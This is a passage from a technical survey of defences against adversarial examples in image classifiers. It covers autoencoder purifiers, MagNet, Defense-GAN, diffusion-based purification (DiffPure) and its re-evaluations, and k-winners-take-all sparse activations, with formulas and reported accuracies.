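Suppose instead that the second value carries information. The input (0.1, 0.5) has a score of 1.6, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.4 to flip it. Projection reduces both the score and the required budget to 0.1. The input (−0.1, 0.5) has a score of 1.4 before projection and −0.1 after, so the purified system misclassifies it even without an attack. For an input of the positive class, the attacker needs a budget of (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 without the autoencoder and x₁ with it. The projection therefore helps only when x₁ is larger than x₂.

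Training the autoencoder does not test whether that condition holds. A linear autoencoder that minimises squared error keeps the directions along which the data vary most, the same ones that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. The classes may instead differ along a direction with little variation.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, turn this reasoning into a certificate. Let W be the projection, u the weights of a linear classifier on the projected features, and m(x) the margin, meaning the size of the score when it has the correct sign. No ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than

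m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

can change the label. In the two-dimensional example Wᵀu is (1, 0), its ℓ₁ norm is 1, and the formula gives x₁ again.

They compare ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, which builds each component from a small number of pixels. On MNIST they keep about 5% of the weights in each component. This could matter because it reduces how far an ℓ∞ attacker can move a feature. If a component of unit length is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each weight is 1/28, the ℓ₁ norm is 28, and the attacker can move the feature by 28ε. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, the ℓ₁ norm is about 6.2 and the attacker can move the feature by about 6.2ε. An ℓ₂ attacker can move it by at most ε in both cases, which fits the finding that sparse PCA helped most against ℓ∞ attacks.

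On MNIST, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 was below 80% with ordinary PCA and above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was near chance with ordinary PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. The pattern was the same under the iterative attacks, which had full access to the model.

But those experiments used a small non-linear network after the projection, and the certificate is exact only for a linear one. In theory, sparsity lowers an upper bound on ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for fixed u, but training chooses a new u for each projection and could make this norm larger. Steunou and colleagues say that margins stayed competitive in practice. Their other dataset is a two-class greyscale version of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes against frogs, so the results are weak evidence about harder images. The advantage was slight under the gradient-free Square attack.

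### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio's answer to their own negative result was to stop adding a separate purifier and train the classifier itself to ignore small changes. They borrowed the idea from the contractive autoencoder, which pays a penalty when its code reacts strongly to its input. Ideally the penalty would measure how fast the network's output y changes with its input x, through the matrix of derivatives ∂y/∂x. That was too expensive to compute, so the Deep Contractive Network penalises each layer separately, adding

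Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

to the ordinary loss, where hⱼ is the output of layer j and λⱼ sets the strength of the penalty.

The average distortion needed for a successful attack rose from 0.084 to 0.107 for the smallest network and from 0.095 to 0.106 for the convolutional one, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Clean error rose from 1.8% to 2.3% and from 0.9% to 1.2%, respectively. Training with Gaussian noise alone produced most of the increase in distortion. For the network with layers of 200 units, distortion was 0.099 with noise and 0.102 with the penalty, at the same clean error.

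The Deep Contractive Network's penalty changes only the weights, so the network is not an architectural defence in the sense used here. Gu and Rigazio concluded that sensitivity to adversarial examples depends more on the training objective than on the network's structure. They tested the Deep Contractive Network with a variant of the earliest attack on deep networks, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that many stronger attacks followed.

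### MagNet

Three years later, *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) returned to the separate purifier and added a "detector" before it. The detector runs the input through an autoencoder and rejects it if the reconstruction is too far from the input. Inputs that pass go to a "reformer", another autoencoder, and the classifier labels the reformer's output. The detector is meant to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove small ones. Neither needs adversarial examples for training.

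For CIFAR-10, MagNet also compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after reconstructing an input and rejects the input if they differ too much. The whole system lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

Meng and Chen report accuracies of 92.0% to 100% on MNIST and 76.3% to 100% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. These figures count a rejected input as a correct answer, which is how accuracy under attack could reach 100% on CIFAR-10 when the system gets only 86.8% of clean images right. For one attack, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.3% when the ℓ₂ limit doubled, presumably because the detectors caught more of the images.

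Meng and Chen didn't claim white-box robustness. When they removed the detectors and attacked through a known reformer, accuracy fell to about 0%. They proposed training eight reformers and picking one at random for each input. Accuracy stayed above 90% when MagNet used a different reformer from the one the adversarial examples were made for, and was about 81% with a random pick. This is roughly the accuracy to expect if attacks always succeed when MagNet picks the targeted reformer, one time in eight, and almost never otherwise. The defence therefore depends on examples made for one autoencoder failing on the rest.

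Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can fool MagNet without access to its autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation that fooled all of them. Their objective combined the squared size of the perturbation, a classification loss summed over every reformer, and a penalty for each detector that would reject the image. They also made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, so that an image that passed them would probably pass MagNet's too.

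The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. MagNet did force the attacker to make somewhat larger changes to the images, raising the average ℓ₂ distortion from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. This is some protection, but far less than the original accuracies suggested.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed that MagNet can fail even against attackers who don't know it is there. The attack adds the ℓ₁ norm of the perturbation to the quantity being minimised, which leaves unimportant pixels untouched and concentrates the change in the rest. Using only the undefended classifier, it got past MagNet on up to 90.2% of MNIST images and 79.8% of CIFAR-10 images. The corresponding ℓ₂ attack succeeded on 10% and 52%.

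I would not read too much into the exact size of that gap.

Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet but could not reproduce its published results, so their version may have been weaker. The successful ℓ₁ examples on CIFAR-10 also had a larger ℓ₂ distortion, 0.805 against 0.126.

### Denoisers and generative models

The high-level guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues also cleans the input, but it tries to address the blind spots that Gu and Rigazio had suspected. Its loss compares the classifier's response to the cleaned image with its response to the original, so reconstruction errors count only as much as they affect the classifier. The denoiser won a 2017 competition between defences. In 2018 Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser and classifier together with existing techniques and reduced accuracy to 0%.

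PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network that learns to produce or score images like those in the training data, to try to bring inputs closer to the manifold. Both were among the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. PixelDefend shifts each pixel towards a value that its model considers more probable. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier, and described an attack through the purifier as impractical because the gradients vanish. An attack using BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not improve robustness.

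Defense-GAN replaces the input altogether. It searches for the closest image that its generator can produce, and classifies that image instead. In figures collected by Lamb and colleagues, it kept 92% to 93% accuracy on MNIST against a black-box FGSM attack, while adversarial training kept about 97%. They also note that black-box attacks generally did better against it than white-box ones, which is a sign of masked gradients.

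Athalye and colleagues found images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, that looked like the original digit, and that the classifier got wrong. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, but the actual search tends to return a different one, which disturbed the attack. The purifier still kept 55% accuracy in their tests, and part of that seems to come from the imperfect search. Diffusion models, covered in the next section, are a later attempt to purify inputs with a much better generative model.

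### Autoencoders on hidden layers

Lamb and colleagues moved the autoencoder inside the classifier. They reasoned that the data manifold has a simpler shape in the hidden layers than in pixel space, so a small autoencoder can more easily detect points that lie off it. A fortified layer adds Gaussian noise to the hidden activations, then passes them through an encoder and decoder before they reach the next layer.

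The autoencoders and the classifier train together on clean and adversarial inputs. One loss trains each autoencoder to reconstruct h from a noisy version of it. Another trains it to map the activations of an adversarial example to those of the clean original. This second loss can help with adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, because the layer learns to recover the original activations instead of only moving points to the nearest likely place.

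The gains over adversarial training alone are small. On CIFAR-10 under FGSM at ε = 0.03, accuracy rose from 79.34% to 81.80%. An autoencoder on the input reached 79.77%, which somewhat supports working in hidden layers instead. On MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.1, accuracy rose from 96.98% to 98.09%.

Some of these comparisons are less reliable than they look. For MNIST under FGSM, Lamb and colleagues report 96.36% accuracy for adversarial training and 97.97% for the fortified network. But adversarial training alone reaches 99.2% if the network uses leaky ReLU units, which let a small fraction of each negative value through, so changing the activation function raised accuracy more than adding the autoencoder did.

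The CIFAR-10 tests used only FGSM, with the same settings in training and testing. The network without fortified layers kept 79.57% accuracy at ε = 0.3, slightly more than at ε = 0.03, a budget ten times smaller. Each network had trained on its own budget, but it is hard to believe that such a large perturbation does no extra harm, and a stronger attack would probably have lowered accuracy much further. Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where PGD with a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero, which rules out the crudest kind of masking. They also acknowledge that fortified layers have been shown to help only in combination with adversarial training.

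### Structure-to-Signal autoencoders

In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) tried to change what an attacker can learn from the gradient. They trained a large autoencoder on about 100 million unlabelled photographs, then froze the encoder and adjusted the decoder using gradients from the classifier, so that the rebuilt image kept the information needed for classification. Since the encoder was not trained on classes, gradients passed back through it should mostly reflect edges and other structure.

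Adding the autoencoder changed the gradients of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their similarity to the original gradients was only 0.17, where 1 means identical. White-box attacks on ImageNet became much less effective, and none fooled the defended classifiers completely.

Folz and colleagues then computed perturbations on the classifier alone and fed the resulting images through the full system. Under FGSM and its iterative version, the defended classifiers did no better than undefended ones. For ResNet-50, the iterative attack at a relative ℓ₂ distortion of 0.05 reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%, with or without the autoencoder. Carlini and Wagner's more elaborate attack transferred less well.

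The paper presents this as a hypothetical, especially hostile scenario in which an attacker has found a way around the defence. But the attack needs only the original classifier, so someone who had never heard of the autoencoder would run the same attack. It is also more effective than an attack that uses the full system's gradients, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

Folz and colleagues explain this result by noting that the autoencoder preserves the information that the classifier uses, and that a perturbation computed from the classifier consists of just that information. Adding random noise before the autoencoder recovered some accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images, and the attack in that test did not account for the noise. The published version, *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Palacio, Folz and colleagues, 2020), still attributes the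 robustness to the shift in the gradients. That shift protects only against attackers who use the shifted gradients, and attackers can get better gradients from the classifier alone.

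## Diffusion models that clean the input

Part of Defense-GAN's apparent robustness came from its imperfect search, a step that diffusion models do not need. A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove random noise of every strength, from faint grain to pure static. It creates new images by starting from static and removing the noise bit by bit. To clean an incoming image, it first adds noise and then removes it, a process that is meant to remove the attacker's perturbation as well.

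### Adding noise and removing it

The forward process adds noise in many small steps, usually 1,000. In the most common design, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), step t computes

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 and β_t is a small number that sets how much of it goes in. The image fades slightly at each step while the noise builds up. Because Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, one can also jump straight to any step:

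x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t.

The reverse process relies on a neural network ε_θ(x_t, t) that estimates the noise in x_t. During training, the network sees clean images with known noise added and learns to minimise the squared error of its estimate. One step of noise removal is then

x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z.

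The last term adds a little new noise z, so a DDPM draws random numbers in the reverse process as well as in the forward process. A variant called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) uses the same network but leaves out the new noise, which makes its reverse process deterministic. It can also remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps.

### DiffPure

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It has three stages:

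1. Add noise to the input with the jump formula, up to an intermediate time t*.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Time runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and the CIFAR-10 experiments mostly used t* = 0.1, or 100 of 1,000 steps. The diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples, and the classifier needs no changes.

Their main argument is a theorem about the forward process. As more noise is added to both clean and adversarial images, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, can only shrink. Nie and colleagues conclude that the noise washes out the perturbation.

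*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a typical noise schedule, in which β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, ᾱ is about 0.90. Diffusion models usually rescale images to run from −1 to 1, so on the original scale from 0 to 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16. In any single pixel, that is five times the perturbation budget of 8/255. But the linear classifier from the earlier sections adds up 3,072 values, and the noise mostly cancels in the sum. The noise moves the score by about 0.09, while the perturbation still moves it by 0.91, down from 0.96.

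The noised clean image and the noised adversarial image are therefore about ten standard deviations apart, and anyone who knew the two originals could tell them apart almost every time. The divergence has shrunk, as the theorem guarantees, but it is still large, so the denoiser has to remove the perturbation. The theorem does not cover the denoiser. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly object that DiffPure assumes the two noised distributions are close, when they often differ noticeably.

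### How much noise to add

A small t* leaves much of the perturbation in place, while a large t* erases the content of the image, so the denoiser has to generate some of it anew and may add features of another class. A second theorem by Nie and colleagues bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. The bound is a good reason to avoid a large t*, but it is tightest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing, so it gives no reason to purify.

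In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.15 against attacks that bend the image instead of changing its colours. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and a faster purifier with five denoising steps, and found that robust accuracy kept rising until t* reached 0.2. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tries to avoid the trade-off by purifying several times with a modest amount of noise, so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed.

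Purification also takes longer with larger values of t*, because the reverse process has more steps and each step runs the denoising network once. Nie and colleagues say that DiffPure is too slow for real-time use.

The reported results were better than those of adversarial training. With WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional classifier, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data kept 65.24%. DiffPure also seemed to cope with attacks it had not been prepared for. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks fell to 19.2%, while DiffPure with a similar classifier kept 70.9%.

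### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

A proper attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the loss through the classifier and then back through every denoising step. Each step runs a network with tens of layers. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) put the whole chain at thousands of layers, a depth that can make gradients vanish or explode. Backpropagation normally keeps every layer's intermediate results in memory, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit no more than 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

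Most early tests of diffusion purifiers avoided the problem by using BPDA, with the identity function in place of the purifier on the backward pass. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy under that attack. Nie and colleagues knew this test was not strong enough, so they used the adjoint method for their main results. This method computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process, run in the opposite direction, and needs only constant memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its quality depends on the numerical solver, which turned out not to be good enough.

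Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with an approximation. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in fewer steps, so they built a shortened copy of the purifier, computed gradients through it by ordinary backpropagation, and tested the resulting images on the original purifier. The approximate gradients made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened copy.

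With gradients taken from the shortened copy, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. AutoAttack, usually a minimum test for defences, does not serve that purpose well for purifiers this random.

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without any approximation. The attacker stores only the image at each step, then works backwards one step at a time, recomputing that step's internal results, using them for the gradient and discarding them. This requires extra computation. Kang and colleagues used this method for their attack, DiffAttack, and could handle 1,000 steps with almost constant memory, whereas an earlier implementation ran out of memory before 30 steps.

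DiffAttack also adds a second term to the classification loss that the attacker maximises. This term rewards differences between the image at a given step while noise is being added and the image at the same step while noise is being removed. It gives the attack useful gradients at intermediate steps, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on gradients that have to pass through the whole chain. Adding the term at steps spread evenly over the process worked better than adding it only near the beginning or the end.

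### From 70.64% to about 46%

The following results are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNet-70-16 is a larger version of WideResNet-28-10.

| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, 20 draws | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | Shortened copy | 46.84% |
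| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | DiffAttack | Full | 46.88% |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack, 20 draws | Adjoint | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | Shortened copy | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | DiffAttack | Full | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | Apparently WideResNet-70-16 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws | Full | 45.83% |

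The figures of 46.84% and 45.83% probably belong to different classifiers, rather than marking consecutive steps of progress. Li and colleagues compare their result with 71.29% and 51.13%, the two earlier figures for the larger network. On that comparison, full gradients lowered accuracy by another five points. Doubling either the draws or the attack steps made no further difference, which suggests that this kind of attack had reached its limit.

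The two different methods gave similar results, but the near-perfect agreement between 46.84% and 46.88% is partly luck. Lee and Kim tested 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about two points. Every accuracy that Kang and colleagues report for DiffAttack is a multiple of 1/128, so they probably tested no more than 128 images at a time, which would give a sampling error of over four points.

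The two attacks did not always give similar results. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5, DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 kept 79.45% robust accuracy against Lee and Kim's attack, but only 64.06% against DiffAttack. That gap is too big to be sampling error, so the shortened copy of the purification process is evidently not always accurate enough to guide an attack.

The re-evaluations moved DiffPure from five points ahead of adversarial training to more than 16 points behind. In Lee and Kim's tests, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. DiffPure's results against unfamiliar attacks came from the same adjoint gradients and are presumably inflated as well.

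Black-box attacks would not have revealed the problem. In tests by Kang and colleagues, DiffPure kept 82.81% accuracy under the Square attack and 83.37% under SPSA, both well above the accuracy originally claimed.

### Giving the attacker the random numbers

One result in the original DiffPure paper had suggested that much of the method's robustness came from randomness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic equivalent, clean accuracy rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a reason to keep the randomness.

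Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested how much robustness remains when the attacker knows the exact random numbers the purifier will use at test time. The purifier still adds the same noise, but the attacker can now treat the purifier as a fixed function with an ordinary gradient.

One study built a DDPM purifier and a DDIM purifier, both with a smaller denoising network than the original, and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10. Under 20-step PGD averaged over ten draws, robust accuracy was 47.27% for DDPM and 42.19% for DDIM. When the attacker knew only the forward noise, the DDIM version lost almost all its robustness, while the DDPM version, which still had secret noise in its reverse process, kept much of it. The DDPM version collapsed only when the attacker knew both the forward and reverse noise.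 This is evidence against the idea that forward noise protects the image by washing out the perturbation, since revealing that noise should then have affected both versions about equally.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) quotes a remaining accuracy of 16.8% in this setting. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier sequence from 70.64% to 45.83%, because the purifier used a smaller network and the attacker had information that the earlier attackers lacked.

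Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers are poor at removing perturbations and mostly prevent the attacker from finding the best direction for an attack. An adversarially trained network barely reacts to perturbations in any direction. A diffusion purifier reacts sharply to perturbations in some directions once its random draws are known, but an attacker who doesn't know the draws has to average over them and ends up perturbing the input in a different direction.

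### Purified images end up further away

Liu and Wei tested the usual explanation by measuring whether purification brings an adversarial image closer to the clean original. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at ε = 8/255 and purified the results with three samplers. One of these, "reverse only", runs the denoising steps without first adding the forward noise.

| Sampler | ℓ2 distance before purification | After purification |
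|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.64 |
| Reverse only | 1.15 | 3.08 |
| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.81 |

The purified images were further from the clean ones than the attacked images were in every case. The largest change to any single value also grew, from 0.031 to 0.316 with DDPM, and SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same happened on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with random noise in place of an attack. This probably also explains some of BPDA's weakness here, since the identity function is a poor substitute for such a purifier.

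Purification did bring the adversarial images closer to the clean images when each set was compared as a whole. But the purifiers that did this best were not consistently the most robust, so this closeness does not explain the robustness either.

Most of the displacement comes from the purifier's randomness. Liu and Wei randomly perturbed a clean image within the attacker's budget. The perturbed images lay at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. Purifying them with fresh noise each time increased this distance to 3.28, while using the same noise for all of them reduced it to 0.24. They estimate that changing the noise affects the output about 170 times as much as changing the input within the budget.

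When its random numbers are fixed, a diffusion purifier moves the whole neighbourhood of an image to a new place and shrinks it to about a quarter of its width. The new centre is the purified version of the clean image, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point. If the classifier classifies the anchor point correctly, robustness depends mainly on how close the perturbed images stay to that point after purification, because a smaller neighbourhood is less likely to cross a decision boundary. The anchor point's distance from the original image matters little.

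### Why the neighbourhood shrinks

The contraction comes from the denoiser's tendency to move images towards more probable ones. Liu and Wei illustrate it with Gaussian data. Suppose the data have variance σ² in some direction, and the purifier takes a step of size h up the gradient of the log probability. Two inputs that differ by d in that direction will then differ by

(1 − h/σ²) · d.

With h = 0.01, each step keeps 99% of the difference in a direction where natural images vary a lot (σ² = 1), and 90% is left after ten steps. In a direction where they hardly vary (σ² = 0.02), each step keeps half, and a thousandth is left after ten steps. The linear autoencoder in the previous section did the same thing more abruptly: it kept one direction and deleted the other. Perturbations along the data manifold survive almost intact here too. The forward process contributes very little, since it shrinks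 all differences by at most a tenth.

The compression rate is the ratio of a small random perturbation's size after purification to its size before. For DDPM at 100 steps it is 0.231, so a budget of 8/255 is roughly equivalent to one of 1.8/255 against the bare classifier at the anchor point. To predict robust accuracy, Liu and Wei measure the smallest perturbation that fools the bare classifier at each anchor point and count the images for which it exceeds the compressed budget. They compare these predictions with the results of PGD attacks that have access to the random draws.

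| Sampler, 100 steps | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, draws known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Reverse only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are good, and gradient masking in the purifier could not have produced them, because they don't depend on gradients through it. They are somewhat too high for two of the samplers. Averaging over random directions would tend to cause this, because an attacker can look for directions in which the purifier compresses less.

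The theory also fits the finding that the forward step is unnecessary. Leaving it out raised accuracy from 23.7% to 34.9%, and *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) also reports that DiffPure is more robust without it.

### The part that comes from randomness

Liu and Wei split a purifier's measured robustness into two parts. The genuine part remains when the attacker knows the purifier's random draws, and they attribute it to compression. The rest exists only because the attacker doesn't know the draws. For DDPM on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the draws. An undefended network would have scored about zero, so the genuine part is not negligible.

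They explain the rest with a geometric model in which each fixed draw has one direction where the system is easy to fool, and a perturbation succeeds if its component in that direction exceeds some threshold. Perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws with EOT raised the correlation with the best direction for the actual draw to 0.17. In this model, an attacker with a correlation of 0.17 uses only about a sixth of the ℓ2 budget effectively.

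To test the geometry, they gradually turned random perturbations of 1,000 images towards the adversarial direction and measured an undefended classifier's accuracy. It stayed high for a while and then dropped sharply, as the geometric model predicts. But none of their attacks on the purifier had a correlation between 0.2 and 1, so nobody has observed how robustness declines over most of that range.

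The protection attributed to randomness depends heavily on the attack. It is 36 points with Liu and Wei's own EOT figure. Li and colleagues reached 45.83% without knowing the random draws, which would leave about 22 points if the two set-ups were otherwise comparable. Some of the apparent protection was due to a weak EOT attack.

### May an attacker know the draws?

Liu and colleagues argue that the assumption is sometimes realistic, because computers generate pseudo-random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and an attacker who learns the seed can reproduce every draw. Fixing the draws also helps with diagnosis, even if no one could do it in practice, because it separates what the purifier removes from what it merely hides.

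A defender can reply that the random draws are not part of the design. Attackers are usually assumed to know every detail the defender has fixed and to choose their attack afterwards, but a DiffPure system draws its noise after the image arrives. If the random numbers come from a secure source, the attacker has no seed to learn. EOT is meant for attackers who know how the system draws its noise but not which noise it will draw.

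The defender is closer to right about how a real attack works, and I think 45.83% is a fairer estimate of DiffPure's accuracy on a single attempt than 16.8% or 23.7%.

Liu and Wei go further and call the whole random part gradient masking. But for a system that draws new noise each time, the relevant adversarial example is a single image that fools it under most draws. Fixing the draws shows only that each draw has its own adversarial example. When Liu and Wei tested images made for one draw under a different draw, the system still classified 77.4% of them correctly.

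An experiment by Lee and Kim offers some evidence that images which fool most draws are rarer than this account implies. They purified each image up to 40 times and combined the predictions. This averages away most of the randomness, so EOT attacks nearly the same system that the test uses. If robustness depended mainly on a mismatch between the attacked and tested systems, robust accuracy should have dropped. It stayed about the same, and clean accuracy rose, by 8.17 points at t* = 0.2. However, these attacks used a shortened copy of the purifier with five denoising steps, and attacks using full gradients might have succeeded more often.

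Testing each adversarial image only once also favours the defender. Suppose an image fools the purifier on 20% of random noise draws. A single test will usually count it as correctly classified, but an attacker who can submit it ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The defender could prevent this by always using the same noise for the same image, but the noise would then be a fixed function of the input, and keeping it secret would mean keeping part of the design secret. Voting over many purifications avoids that problem but multiplies the already heavy computation.

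### Later purifiers

Guidance was one of the earliest attempts to improve on DiffPure. The guided diffusion purifier (GDMP) steers the reverse process so that the output stays close to the input, which should preserve the image's content. With squared error as the measure of closeness, GDMP kept 75.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but only 24.06% when Lee and Kim attacked it with gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier. Under their attack, the same purifier kept 38.44% without guidance and only 6.88% with SSIM guidance. Guidance evidently lowered accuracy because keeping the output close to the input also keeps more of the perturbation.

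Lee and Kim's own purifier cleans the image eight times, with 30 steps of noise in the first four rounds and up to 125 in the last two. It repeats this procedure ten times and combines the predictions, using about 4,700 runs of the denoising network per image. They report 55.82% for WideResNet-28-10 under PGD with EOT, nine points more than DiffPure in the same test. Only Lee and Kim ran that attack, and they again used a shortened copy because full gradients would not fit in memory. Full gradients lowered their figure for DiffPure with the larger classifier, so 55.82% is best read as an upper bound that could fall by several points.

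To build their adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), Li and colleagues trained a pretrained diffusion model further on noised adversarial images. The perturbation is at full strength at step t* and shrinks to zero by step 0, and the network learns to estimate the random noise plus a share of the perturbation. This removes the need to assume that noise has made clean and adversarial images alike.

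In the ADBM paper's own evaluation, which used full-gradient attacks, ADBM was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, at similar clean accuracy. The paper also reports that ADBM did much better than adversarial training against types of attack that neither had seen in training. So DiffPure's advantage on unfamiliar attacks seems partly real, even though the original figures were too high.

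Liu and colleagues also add adversarial perturbations to the denoiser's training, after reshaping them to look more like Gaussian noise, and report gains across several purifiers. Like Li and colleagues, they evaluated their own defence. Both methods lose some of DiffPure's original appeal because they need adversarial examples to train the purifier.

A deterministic purifier would avoid the dispute over random draws. DDIM comes close because its only randomness is the forward noise. In tests by Li and colleagues, it kept 42.16% robust accuracy with five reverse steps, while DDPM fell to 31.25%. Using fewer steps reduces the compute needed and makes full gradients practical to calculate. But DDIM compresses less than DDPM, and when Liu and Wei revealed its forward noise, its robust accuracy was only 10.9%.

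The reverse-only sampler compresses more. At 150 steps, its compression rate was 0.177 and it kept 43.0% accuracy under PGD when the attacker knew every random draw. The adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues keeps a similar 44.04% under AutoAttack, but here neither the classifier nor the purifier was trained on adversarial examples. PGD alone is a weaker test than AutoAttack against a fixed function, so the true figure may be lower than 43.0%. The best adversarially trained networks now score about 30 points higher.

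## Sparse activations

Unlike purifiers, defences based on sparse activations change the classifier itself, so that fewer of its units pass on a perturbation. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a layer's activations are sparse if most of them are zero. Which activations are zero depends on the input, whereas a network with sparse weights, such as a pruned network, lacks the same connections for every input. A network can have either kind of sparsity without the other.

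### Two reasons that pull apart

One argument for sparse activations is that small perturbations can't pass through silent units. A silent unit adds nothing to the sums in the next layer, so an attacker can't change those sums through it unless the perturbation activates it.

The other argument is that sparsity can make the gradient useless to an attacker. If units compete for a fixed number of active slots, a small change in the input can replace one active unit with another, which makes the output jump. The gradient reflects only the units that are currently active, so it can't be used to predict the jump.

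These arguments conflict because the first requires the same units to win before and after the perturbation, while the second requires even the smallest perturbation to change which units win.

Suppose two units have activations of 1.00 and 0.99, and the layer keeps only the larger. The next layer gives the first unit a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, so the output is 1.00. If an attacker raises the second activation by 0.02, to 1.01, the layer keeps that unit instead and the output jumps to −1.01. If the layer had kept both units, the output would have moved only from 0.01 to −0.01.

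Before the swap, the gradient is 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, so raising the second appears to have no effect. The gradient would be the same if the second unit's weight were +1, which would make the swap harmless. The defence masks gradients by design, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart from the gradient, even though the adversarial example still exists.

If two units had activations of 1.00 and 0.50, a change of 0.02 could not make the second unit win. This kind of sparsity can give real robustness, but only when the winning units' activations are well above those of the losing units.

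### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built a defence on the second argument. They replaced ReLU throughout a network with the function

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the output of a whole layer. Layers differ in size, so the designer sets a sparsity ratio γ instead of k, and a layer with N outputs keeps k = ⌊γN⌋ of them. In a convolutional layer, all channels and positions compete together. With 64 channels of 32 × 32 values and γ = 0.1, for example, 6,553 of the 65,536 outputs survive.

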